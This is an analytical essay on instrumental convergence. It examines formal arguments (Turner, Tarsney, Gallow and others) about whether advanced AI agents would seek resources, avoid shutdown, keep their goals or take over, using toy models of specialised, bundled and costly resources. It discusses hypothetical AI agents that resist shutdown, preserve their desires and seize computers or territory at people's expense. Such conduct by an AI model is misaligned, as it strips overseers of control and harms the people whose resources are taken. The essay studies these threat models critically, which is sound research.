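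Suppose the rest of the world offers 30 places to settle and Dreamland offers 1,000. If rewards are random and independent, 97 per cent of farsighted agents choose Dreamland. If the agents instead see all the sheep-counting as one outcome, the figure drops to 1 in 31, or about 3 per cent.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then teaching AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, and would value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but thinks accepting it means giving up the kind of counting that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown.

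I think the best reply is to keep counting outcomes, but to treat states as the same outcome when they share the features that goals depend on. Turner and Tadepalli already do this in part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. They consider reward functions that depend only on which items the player holds at the end, such as keys and swords, so two screens that show the same items get the same reward, however else they differ. If goals depend on features like these, and all the states in Dreamland share them, Dreamland counts as a single outcome and so does shutdown. An agent could still have good reason to avoid both, provided the outside world offers many outcomes that differ in ways the agent might care about.

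The choice of features can make a large difference. In the example of the two doors, one leads to 30 end states and the other to 3. If the 3 are alike in every feature that matters, they count as one outcome, and 30 out of 31 random agents choose the door with 30. If instead the 30 are alike, only 1 agent in 4 chooses that door.

So the reply defends the theorems against Dreamland, but it needs an assumption about which differences between outcomes agents are likely to care about, and the theorems can't supply it. Whether a resource counts as convertible depends mostly on that assumption. Sand, for example, makes many outcomes possible if goals are about patterns of grains, but very few if they are about keys and swords. Tarsney's ranking of options by sets of lotteries, discussed in the next section, is another way to compare what resources make possible.

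### Most reassignments and most agents

Even with the right outcomes, it is unclear what counting the rearrangements of a reward function predicts, because an agent acts on the reward function it has. In Thorstad's example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values gives a reward function that favours robbery, but it does not follow that he could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder as options would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

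Whether a count of possible cases is a good guide to what to expect depends on how the actual case came about. Almost every ordering of a pack of cards is a jumble, so we should expect a jumble after a thorough shuffle, but not in a new pack from the factory. Thorstad thinks training a capable AI system on reasonably good data is not much like shuffling. The theorems cannot settle this, because their model does not include training.

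Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They argue that since most reward functions lead to power-seeking, designers need a specific reason to think that theirs will not. They say they are not worried that people will build agents with randomly selected goals. They also admit that they could prove little of interest without assuming that rewards have the same distribution in every state, because a tailored distribution could make any part of the environment look convergent.

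They mention cleaning rooms, creating a vaccine and making coffee to show that the pattern extends to goals people might actually choose. A deactivated agent can do none of these, so the examples support their claim about shutdown quite well. How well they support the claim about resources depends on the resource. All three agents could use electricity, but only the one creating a vaccine has an obvious use for a stock of viral samples.

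Thorstad also argues that keeping options open may not lead an agent to take resources at other people's expense, because disempowering humans might itself close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He takes this point from Gallow, whose finding about agents' later choices concerns the drawbacks of acquiring resources.

### How the AI selects its plans

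The original theorems are about optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to agents that need not be optimal, or even competent in the usual sense, as long as their decision procedure is retargetable. Roughly, this means that for every setting of the agent's goal that leads it to choose from the smaller set of outcomes, there are other settings that would lead it to choose from the larger set. Agents that maximise expected utility meet this condition in the right environments. So do agents that settle for any outcome above a threshold, agents that merely choose better outcomes more often than worse ones, and agents that *minimise* utility.

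A procedure that makes the same choice whatever goal it is given does not meet the condition. If it always leaves a resource alone, the number of outcomes the resource would open makes no difference.

It also matters whether the agent values its actions or their consequences. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If an agent assigns rewards to the moves themselves, at least four fifths of the ways to reassign those rewards among the moves favour something other than climbing down or are indifferent, so a typical agent of this kind dies. If it assigns rewards to what happens later, most reward functions favour climbing down, because nearly all later outcomes require being alive. An agent that values only the moves themselves would also have no general reason to collect resources, since it does not care what they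 lead to.

How easily an agent can be retargeted also depends on its ability. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, so no reward for distant items will make it fetch them. They expect a better explorer, such as Go-Explore, to be much easier to retarget, and they speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

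For resources, this means that an outcome counts only if the agent can find a way to reach it. Turner and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a lottery ticket. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be strange to say the buyer has the power to win. In their formal version, one branch leads to two end states that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but reaching two of them requires the agent to hit on a single action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An optimal agent has more power in the branch with three end states. An agent still learning by trial and error effectively has only one option in that branch, so it does better in the one with two. Raw materials may be similar for an agent that lacks the chemistry to use them, because they are convertible in principle but the agent knows only one or two uses for them.

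Some people try to avoid assumptions about the AI by counting plans instead of goals. They argue that most plans for achieving something very difficult are dangerous, whatever kind of AI carries them out. But this count predicts what an AI will do only if we also assume something about how it picks a plan. Suppose 100 plans would cure a disease, and 95 of them begin with seizing the world's computers. An AI that picks among these at random will seize the computers 95 per cent of the time. An AI that rejects any plan involving theft will use one of the other five, though it may have to search longer or accept a lower chance of success.

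The convertibility of computers affects how large that sacrifice is. If computers speed up every stage of the work, plans without extra computers are likely to be much worse, and an AI that cares only about the cure will not choose them. If computers help with only one stage, and something else can do that job well, the sacrifice may be small enough that even a mild dislike of theft leads the AI to accept it.

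## How much convergence is left when resources are specialised?

In the Bit Universe, agents have a strong incentive to strip energy from regions they do not care about, because a unit of energy from any region can flip a bit in any other. Changing that rule removes the incentive for some agents but not others.

### Red energy

Suppose there are three regions, *g*, *h* and *k*. Burning a bit in *h* yields "red" energy, which can flip bits only in *g*. Energy from *g* works only in *g*, and energy from *k* only in *k*, so that no other fuel can replace red energy. Region *h* starts as 1111, and *g* and *k* start as 0000. As before, agents want 1s in the regions they value, and no agent here values *h*.

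| What the agent values | Best total without *h* | Best total with *h* |
|---|---|---|
| *g* only | 2 | 4 |
| *k* only | 2 | 2 |
| *g* and *k* equally | 4 | 6 |

The first and third agents burn all of *h*, as they would under the original rules. The second can collect four units of red energy but has nowhere to spend them. Red energy does not make a better plan possible for this agent, so Theorem 2 of Benson-Tilsen and Soares does not apply to it.

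Theorem 1 still applies because this agent loses nothing by burning *h*, so one optimal strategy burns *h* and another leaves it alone. But if we give the agent a weight of 0.01 for each 1 in *h*, leaving *h* alone is worth 2.04 and burning it all is worth 2, so the agent doesn't touch it. With the same weight, the agent that values *g* would still burn all of *h*, because burning it is worth 4 and leaving it alone is worth 2.04.

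A slight liking for burning things would break the tie the other way. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. If slight likings and aversions are equally common, about half of the agents with no use for *h* will burn it anyway. Outside the model, however, gathering things takes time and effort that an agent could usually spend on something it wants, so most agents with no use for *h* will probably leave it alone.

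A better reason to gather red energy without a present use for it is that a use may turn up. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, describe one kind of power as the ability to reach a fixed goal in many different circumstances. If two people are taking a bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more of this power, because the bus may break down. Suppose the agent that values *k* thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that red energy will work in *k* after all, and that it will find out in time to use it. The energy would then be worth 2 extra points with probability 0.1, or 0.2 on average, which is more than the 0.04 the agent gives up by burning *h*.

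An agent that is unsure what it will need later has some reason to collect specialised resources. Levinstein and Rushing add that how well a resource prepares an agent depends on the agent's goal and on what it can already do. Money is not especially useful to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is a much better way to get to work on time for someone who can drive.

If red energy works in only one of the 20 regions besides *h*, and each agent values only one of those regions, with each region equally likely, then 1 agent in 20 has a present use for *h*. If all energy worked everywhere, every agent without enough fuel of its own would have a present use for *h*.

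### Two ways to have more power

Tarsney's framework allows the same comparison without regions or fuel. An agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each complete plan gives the agent a lottery over outcomes, so at each position the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from. The agent has more power at positions where this set is larger, and different meanings of "larger" give different definitions of power.

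The predictions are about random agents. Tarsney draws their utility functions from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- It rules nothing out, so every range of possible utility functions has some chance of coming up.
- The chance that an agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would have no goals.

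A random agent maximises expected utility and chooses at random when options tie. A result has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

On the first definition, which I will call inclusion, one option gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and at least one more. By Proposition 1, a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the option with more power. No agent can prefer the smaller set, because the larger one contains everything in it. Some utility functions rank the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set, and the second condition gives those functions a positive probability. Agents with any other utility function are indifferent and split evenly, so more than half of all agents choose the option with more power.

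When resources are specialised, the share of agents that take a given resource may be only just above one half. Suppose a resource is useful to 1 random agent in 10 and taking it has no downside. The agents that can use it take it, and so do half of the rest, for a total of 55 per cent. This is enough to make the resource a convergent instrumental goal in the sense of Proposition 1. But if taking it has even a tiny downside, all the agents that have no use for it refuse, and the share drops to 10 per cent.

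The second definition requires the set of lotteries to expand in every direction, so that every old lottery lies strictly inside the new set and the agent can shift it slightly towards any outcome. By Proposition 2, a random agent will then choose more power with probability 1. The proof is that an agent with goals doesn't value all outcomes equally, so it can improve on the best lottery in the old set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every such agent therefore gains something from the new set, and will accept a small enough loss or risk to get it.

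A specialised resource usually gives an agent more power only in the first sense, while a general-purpose resource does so in the second. Tarsney puts money and other all-purpose resources in the second group, with the reservation about idealization quoted earlier. His other examples need less idealization. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and it could usually have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because an agent can ignore what it learns. The link between resources and power is weaker because it depends on what the resources can do.

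Tarsney also grants that both definitions are very demanding. Nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities that another would have left open, so the definitions will rarely give a clear ranking of real options.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose there are three outcomes, and each has a one in three chance of happening if the agent does nothing. A specialised resource would let the agent raise the chance of outcome 1 to two thirds, leaving one sixth for each of the others. If the agent's utilities for the outcomes are u₁, u₂ and u₃, using the resource is worthwhile when:

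(2/3)u₁ + (1/6)u₂ + (1/6)u₃ > (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3

This simplifies to u₁ > (u₂ + u₃)/2, so the resource helps agents that value outcome 1 more than the average of the other two. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this is true of exactly half of all agents.

Now suppose a general-purpose resource could do the same for whichever outcome the agent chose. The agent would choose its favourite, which is always better than the average of the other two unless it values all three equally. The resource therefore helps almost every agent. It also gives a bigger benefit on average, raising expected utility by 0.125, compared with about 0.049 for the specialised one. (Agents that leave a resource unused count as gaining zero.)

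The figure of one half depends on how the agents' utilities are distributed. The next table shows the share of agents that benefit from a specialised resource that raises the chance of one outcome and lowers the chances of all the others equally.

| Kind of agent | 3 outcomes | 10 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Wants exactly one outcome and is indifferent among the rest | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Has independent, uniformly distributed utilities | 1/2 | 1/2 |
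| Is content with every outcome except one | 2/3 | 9/10 |

With *n* outcomes, the resource helps 1 in *n* of the agents that want exactly one outcome. These agents most resemble those in the usual stories about advanced AI, such as a machine that wants only paperclips.

In the last row, a resource with a single use helps nearly every agent, which may seem surprising. An agent that wants only to avoid one bad outcome benefits if the resource makes any other outcome likelier, and it probably does. But this agent gains much less than one that wants a single outcome. Suppose there are 10 outcomes and the resource raises the chance of outcome 1 from 10 to 67 per cent. An agent that wants only outcome 1 sees its chance of success rise by the same amount. An agent that would accept outcome 1 or any of eight others sees its chance rise from 90 to about 96 per cent.

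Making the specialised resource stronger gives the agents that already want it more reason to do so, but it doesn't attract more agents. Even if the resource could make outcome 1 certain, it would help only agents that value outcome 1 more than the average of the other outcomes.

### Choosing between two resources

Suppose an agent must choose between two resources, one favouring outcome 1 and the other favouring outcome 2 equally strongly. Swapping the outcome labels turns one resource into the other, so half of random agents would choose each.

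Tarsney builds this kind of relabelling into a looser definition of power. One option gives more power than another if, after some relabelling of outcomes, it offers everything the other does and something extra. This covers many more pairs of options, but Proposition 3 guarantees only that a random agent is *at least* as likely to choose more power. His example is a choice between going up and going down:

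| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers a relabelled copy of the lottery above, plus an extra lottery. But agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, those with the opposite preference go down, and the two groups are equally large. The extra lottery only gives more of outcome 2 to agents that were going down anyway. Similarly, more of a specialised resource can help the agents that already had a use for it without giving other agents a reason to want it.

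Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no single ranking of options by power can predict, for every pair of options, which one most random agents would choose. The proof uses two options that I will call the veto and the boost. When there are three possible outcomes, the veto lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with a chance of one half each. The boost lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to three fifths, leaving one fifth for each of the others.

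An agent that is "easy to please" gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0, so the veto is worth 1 to it and the boost only 4/5. An agent that is "hard to please" gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, so the veto is worth 1/2 to it and the boost 3/5. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which almost all agents are close to the first kind, and another in which almost all are close to the second. Whichever resource a ranking puts higher, it will be wrong about nearly every agent in one of these populations.

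One measure Tarsney considers is the highest probability an agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. The veto scores about 0.69 and the boost 0.65, so the measure wrongly predicts that hard-to-please agents will prefer the veto.

The veto and the boost are both general-purpose, since an agent can aim either at any outcome, and either is better than equal chances for almost everyone. When resources are specialised, the one most agents choose also depends on how demanding the agents are. Suppose one resource can only prevent outcome 1, and another can only raise its chance to two thirds. Two thirds of hard-to-please agents want something other than outcome 1, so they take the resource that prevents it. Two thirds of easy-to-please agents are content with outcome 1, so they take the resource that promotes it. With 10 outcomes, the majorities rise to nine tenths,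 still in opposite directions. Without knowing how demanding the agents were, someone who knew everything about the two resources could be wrong about 90 per cent of the agents.

Stronger assumptions about goals make predictions possible again. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, two thirds of agents prefer the veto to the boost, because the veto is better whenever the middle utility is more than a third of the way from the lowest to the highest. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work and says the hard part is justifying the distribution.

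Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power as a single number. They want to design AI systems that increase people's power without knowing what those people want. They start with a list of possible goals, each represented by the set of states in which it has been achieved. For each goal, they take the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay. They apply an exponent greater than 1 (they suggest 2) to each of these figures, add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can choose any one of *k* goals and be sure of attaining it, but can attain only one, has a power of log₂ *k*.

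This doesn't contradict Proposition 5, because the list of goals settles what Tarsney's conditions leave open. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms makes all the goals on the list count equally. We can apply their formula to the veto and the boost, ignoring delay and omitting the logarithm, which doesn't affect the order. If the list contains only the three goals of bringing about a particular outcome, the boost scores 1.08 and the veto 0.75. If we add the three goals of bringing about either of two outcomes, the veto scores 3.75 and the boost 3. A system's designer can choose the list and defend the choice, but anyone using the score to predict what an unknown agent will do needs the list to match the goals such agents are likely to have.

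### Power over nearly everything

Tarsney thinks the gaps in the ranking may not matter much for agents that have a good chance of getting nearly absolute power. No agent, whether easy or hard to please, can have a better option than absolute power, which is the ability to make any outcome certain. Small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good.

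In the example with three outcomes, suppose an agent could give any outcome a 98 per cent chance, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. A hard-to-please agent's chance of success would rise from 33 to 98 per cent, and an easy-to-please agent's from 67 to 99 per cent. Tarsney concludes that this sort of power will tempt most agents, unless they can expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. He adds that we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power.

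The argument is a good one if an agent can only acquire power as a whole. Suppose instead that near-absolute power over ten outcomes consists of ten specialised resources, each of which gives control over one outcome. An agent that wants just one of these outcomes would rather have all ten resources than none. But if it can acquire them separately, it needs only the one that controls that outcome and has no use of its own for the other nine.

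An agent might still take specialised resources to keep them from a rival, who could use them to get in its way. The strength of this motive depends on who the other agents are. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they will go along with whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and none has a reason to take that power from the others. When agents want different things and will not give way, one agent's power comes partly at the expense of another's, so even a resource with no other use may be worth denying to a rival.

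### When resources come in bundles

An agent sometimes has to take several resources together. A valley may contain timber, copper, fresh water and a good harbour, and an agent that wants any one of these has a reason to occupy the whole valley. Someone defending convergent acquisition can therefore accept that every resource is specialised and still predict that most agents will seize territory.

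Real mineral deposits fit this description. They typically contain a complex mix of commodities, and most metal mines extract more than one product, according to *Modeling interconnected minerals markets with multicommodity supply curves*. Zinc deposits, for example, are the source of about 95 per cent of the world's indium, 70 per cent of its germanium and all of its cadmium, according to *Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts*, a study of the metals used in solar panels.

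Bundles of resources could restore convergence quickly as they come to include more types. Suppose each type of resource serves any given goal with probability 0.1, independently of the other types. A territory with *m* types is then useless for a given goal with probability 0.9ᵐ, so the share of goals it serves is 1 − 0.9ᵐ.

| Types of resource in the territory | Share of goals served |
|---|---|
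| 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the probability of 0.1 or shown that it is the same for every type. If it were 0.01, a territory with 22 types would serve only 20 per cent of goals, and reaching 90 per cent would take 230 types.

The assumption of independence is just as important, because types of resource that occur together often have related uses. Several metals from zinc mines go into solar panels, so an agent with no use for one may well have no use for the others. If all 22 types in a territory served exactly the same goals, the share would be 10 per cent, the same as with one type.

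In a less extreme case, suppose that half of all goals get no help from any of these resources, and that each type serves any given goal in the other half with probability 0.2. Each type still serves 10 per cent of goals overall, but 10 types now serve 45 per cent of goals instead of 65, and 22 types serve just under 50 per cent instead of 90. Adding more types can never take the share above half.

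Dependence can also increase the share of goals that the territory serves. If each of 10 types of resource served a different tenth of all goals, the territory would serve every goal. The calculation also leaves out the effect of combining resources. Iron ore is of little use without fuel to smelt it, so a territory with both may serve goals that neither would serve alone.

Even if 90 per cent of agents want something in the territory, they mostly want different types of resource. On average, an agent has a use for 2.2 of the 22 types. If we pick two agents at random, there is an 81 per cent chance that both want something in the territory, but only a 20 per cent chance that they want any of the same types. About three quarters of the pairs in which both agents want something there could therefore divide the territory by type without either giving up anything it had a use for.

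This assumes agents can easily separate the types, and with metals they often can't. By the solar study's figures for 2016, mines produced about 51 grams of indium for every tonne of zinc. At that rate, an agent that wanted a kilogram of indium would have to process enough ore to yield about 20 tonnes of zinc. It would have no use for the zinc, but the mining would still harm anyone living on top of the deposit.

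People also differ from a second random agent in the calculation because, between them, they have uses for most of what a territory is likely to contain. An AI system that wanted even one or two types of resource would therefore probably want something that people use. In one of the cases where Levinstein and Rushing say an AI system might find a takeover worthwhile, it needs great quantities of a raw material that people need too. The bundle calculation supports the claim about needing the same material but not the claim about quantities, because an agent that wants a little copper counts towards the 90 per cent just as much as one that wants all of it.

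## What changes when resources are costly to acquire, convert or hold?

In most of the examples so far, agents had to give up little or nothing to get resources. When they have to give up more, an agent can be better off without a resource even if it has a good use for it.

### Having a resource and pursuing it

Like Thorstad, Gallow denies that agents will pursue something just because it would help them. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one. He doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail.

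Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows. If Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

Sia should still acquire some resources in this example. If the trip takes 20 minutes on foot and 10 by bicycle, Sia should spend 5 minutes fetching a bicycle, but not 12. The goal rules out any resource that takes more time to get than it saves, which includes most of the resources people worry a superintelligence would seize.

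Gallow grants that power would be valuable if "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost. But he says free birthday candles are valuable in the same sense, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will wield them. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from free resources to ones that cost something, but it doesn't show that money and candles are equally attractive. If candles cost a penny each, nearly every agent would lose interest in them, whereas most agents would keep seeking a general-purpose resource until its price exceeded its value for their goals.

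### Drawing desires at random

To find out what Sia would pursue, Gallow draws its desires at random. He starts with a finite set of "worlds", each a complete way that history might go, and gives each world a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers meet three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected number.
- Each number is as likely to be a given distance above that average as the same distance below it.
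- Knowing the numbers for some worlds gives no information about the others.

Sia then maximises expected utility. A world's description includes what Sia did, so Sia can care about spending a year mining as well as what it makes from the ore.

Gallow proves that Sia is as likely to prefer any option A to any option B as to prefer B to A. To see why, suppose we reflect the values Sia assigns to worlds about their average, so that a world 3 points above the average moves to 3 points below it. The reflected desires are as likely as the originals, and they reverse every preference between two options. So if Sia can only take a resource or leave it, the probability that it will take the resource is one half, whatever the resource is.

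With three or more options, Sia's chances of choosing each one can differ. Gallow calls an option convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia has a greater than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* options. He finds three biases in Sia's choices.

The first is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to one world for certain, and each of two others leads to one of two worlds, depending on a coin toss. If the numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Sia chooses the certain option about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent. An average of two random numbers usually lies closer to the middle than a single random number does, so the certain option is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

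Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first prize. Keeping its desires gives Sia the better of two random numbers, while changing them gives it only one. If all the numbers have the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two thirds of the time. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. They argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has.

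Sia favours options that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers five prizes, one a day, and ends when Sia takes one. The first prize has a 20 per cent chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia has an 80 per cent chance of waiting on the first day.

### Why Gallow finds no bias towards resources

Gathering resources does not generally leave less to chance. Gallow thinks new technology and greater intelligence may even leave more to chance, because Sia cannot easily predict what it will do with them.

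The bias towards later choices looks more promising, but Gallow warns that it can favour strange choices. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If Sia's desires are random, then other things being equal it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. A bias towards possible future choices is therefore different from a bias towards staying alive or towards resources.

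As Tarsney notes, Gallow's argument is mainly negative. Gallow finds that convergence on power lacks support, but does not claim to prove that there is no such convergence.

A commenter on a 2023 draft of Gallow's paper objected that none of its models contained an action like gaining resources. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent can edit over a million time steps. Each edit changes one number by 0.01, but an agent that first improves its technology can change a number by 0.1 with each edit. The commenter expected most random agents to begin by improving their technology.

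Gallow replied that an agent that settles on a whole plan in advance is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. The commenter accepted this but said it answered a different question. Suppose there are ten plans, each with a guaranteed outcome, and eight of them begin with acquiring a resource. If Sia's desires for the ten outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but there is an 80 per cent chance that its favourite plan begins with acquiring the resource.

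The commenter is right about this, and Gallow's third bias already allows for it. Gallow said that two biases work against each other in the commenter's example, because more plans begin with the improvement but those plans may leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

Whether most plans begin with a resource depends on how many things the agent can do with it. If only two of the ten plans need the resource, the share falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. In the commenter's example, better technology makes it easier to change any of the 1,000 numbers, so the commenter is assuming that technology is convertible. Gallow does not assume this, which largely explains why he finds no general bias towards resources.

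Other commenters on the draft objected to the condition that the values an agent assigns to different worlds be independent, since an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. This objection matters a great deal for costs because, under Gallow's condition, Sia is as likely to like a year of mining as to dislike it, even if the mining changes nothing else. An agent that wants paperclips would judge the year almost entirely by how many paperclips it had at the end.

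### Do costs fall for a very capable agent?

Some people have told Gallow in conversation that a superintelligence would find resources much less costly to acquire than people do, and so would be more willing to acquire them. He replies that costs depend on what an agent wants, and nobody knows what Sia wants. Bostrom's argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have any goals. Gallow thinks anyone who accepts this thesis should be sceptical of armchair claims about what a superintelligence would count as a cost.

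This answer works well for side effects, because greater intelligence will not make an agent mind felled trees any less. It works less well for the resources an agent uses up in getting more. Suppose a mine burns 30 of every 100 tonnes of fuel it produces, and a better design burns only 10. The better design leaves 90 tonnes instead of 70, which is better for any agent that wants the fuel, whatever it wants the fuel for.

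But the same ability can also make extra resources less useful. If Sia did everything ten times as fast, fetching the bicycle would take 30 seconds instead of 5 minutes, but riding it would save only 1 minute instead of 10. Riding the bicycle would still save twice as much time as fetching it took. To predict that capable agents will acquire more, one has to argue that ability reduces the effort of getting resources by a larger factor than it reduces their benefit.

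### When conversion wastes part of the resource

In the Bit Universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, conversion wastes no energy. In a variant, only a fraction of the energy from region *h* reaches region *g*, and this fraction is the efficiency. The agent wants to flip 100 bits in *g* from 0 to 1, and each flip adds 1 to the agent's utility. Only bits in *h* can be burned for energy, and burning each one lowers its utility by 0.3, perhaps because *h* is full of 1s that the agent values slightly.

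| Efficiency | Bits needed for 100 flips | Cost of burning them | Net gain from burning them | Bits the agent burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 120 | −20 | 0 |

Halving the conversion efficiency from 1 to 0.5 doubles the number of bits the agent burns, but halving it again to 0.25 reduces the number to zero. Each flip costs 0.3 divided by the efficiency, so burning is worthwhile only if the efficiency is above 0.3. Just above 0.3, the agent burns nearly 333 bits, more than three times as many as with perfect conversion.

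An agent that did not mind burning *h* at all would burn 400 bits at an efficiency of 0.25, and 10,000 at an efficiency of 0.01 if *h* were large enough. Low efficiency therefore protects *h* only from agents that mind burning it, and gives an indifferent agent a reason to burn more.

The sudden drop to zero occurs because every flip is worth the same. Suppose instead that the first flip is worth nearly 1 and the value falls steadily to 0 at the hundredth. The agent then makes flips only until the next one is worth less than it costs:

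| Efficiency | Flips made | Bits burned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 25 | about 63 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Acquisition still rises before it falls, but only by about a fifth, and it declines gradually.

Conversion loss also affects how many agents seek a resource, because the loss can differ from goal to goal. Suppose ten agents each want 100 flips worth 1 apiece, and their efficiencies are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. If each burned bit reduces an agent's payoff by 0.3, only the seven agents with efficiencies above 0.3 burn bits in *h*. Among these seven, the less efficient agents burn more. The agent with an efficiency of 0.95 burns about 105 bits, and the one with an efficiency of 0.35 burns about 286. Greater losses can therefore weaken convergence, in that fewer agents seek the resource, while those that still seek it take more.

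A one-off acquisition cost can also deter less efficient agents. If getting access to *h* costs 50 before the agent can burn anything, an agent with an efficiency of 1 still has a net gain of 20, but an agent with an efficiency of 0.5 gains only 40 from burning, so it doesn't seek access.

### When resources do not keep

Energy in the Bit Universe keeps indefinitely, but food spoils, batteries run down and computer chips become obsolete. If a stock loses 5 per cent at each step, about 36 per cent of it is left after 20 steps (0.95²⁰).

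Suppose conversion is perfect again, and the agent gains 1 for each flip and loses 0.3 for each bit it burns, but it has to burn bits now for flips it will make 20 steps later. It needs about 279 bits for 100 flips, so it loses about 84 to gain 100, and burning is still worthwhile. If the flips are 23 steps away, burning is only just worthwhile, and at 24 steps the agent does better to burn nothing.

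An agent that could wait would burn 100 bits just before it needed them, so decay discourages early hoarding unless the agent expects to lose access to the resource or can gather it only slowly.

An agent that gathers slowly faces a different limit. Suppose it can add one unit to its stock at each step, and the stock loses 5 per cent between steps. At 20 units, the stock would lose one unit per step, which is all the agent can add, so it can never build up more than 20 units however long it gathers. Gathering faster would raise the limit but not remove it. An agent that plans far ahead therefore has a reason to convert a perishable resource into something that lasts, even if it loses a good deal in the conversion.

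Economists have a standard way to add up the costs of holding things. Arrow (1966), in *Optimal Capital Policy with Irreversible Investment*, describes a firm that can always buy and sell machinery at the going price. The cost of holding a machine is then the sum of the interest rate, the rate at which the machine wears out and the rate at which its price is falling. If these are 4, 5 and 10 per cent a year, holding $1,000 worth of machines for a year costs about $190, so the firm should buy more only as long as another $1,000 worth would bring in more than that.

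Arrow calls this rule "myopic" because the firm can follow it without forecasting beyond the immediate future. This works only because the firm can sell any machine it no longer needs.

### Paying for flexibility

An agent often knows its goal but not which resources it will need to achieve it. For example, it may want to cure a disease without knowing whether it will need a laboratory or computers.

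Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, where a menu is a set of things from which someone will later pick one. A person with a preference for flexibility never ranks a menu below a smaller menu contained in it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Someone who already knew what they would pick would have no reason to prefer the combined menu to the better of the two. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, a person with such preferences chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes. Roughly:

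value of a menu = sum, over possible future situations, of (probability of the situation × value of the best item on the menu in that situation)

The formula applies equally to an agent whose final goal is fixed but which doesn't yet know which means will work. Suppose the agent is equally likely to need a laboratory or computers, and that the right one is worth 10 to it and the wrong one nothing. If it has to choose now, either one has an expected value of 5. Enough money to buy whichever one it turns out to need is worth 10.

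The agent would therefore accept some conversion loss to stay flexible. If changing the money into equipment wasted 40 per cent of its value, the money would still be worth 6, which is more than 5. With *n* equally likely needs, a specialised resource that meets one of them is worth 10/*n*, and a flexible resource with efficiency *e* is worth 10*e*. The flexible resource is better whenever *e* is greater than 1/*n*. An agent with ten equally likely needs would choose the flexible resource as long as conversion wasted less than 90 per cent of its value.

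This is a good argument for convergence on general-purpose resources, but it depends on uncertainty. Agents with unrelated goals can all be unsure what they will need, which gives each of them a reason to hold something like money. If an agent knows that it will need a laboratory, any conversion loss makes the laboratory a better choice than money. An agent that predicts its own needs very well would therefore have less reason to seek flexible resources than one that is often surprised.

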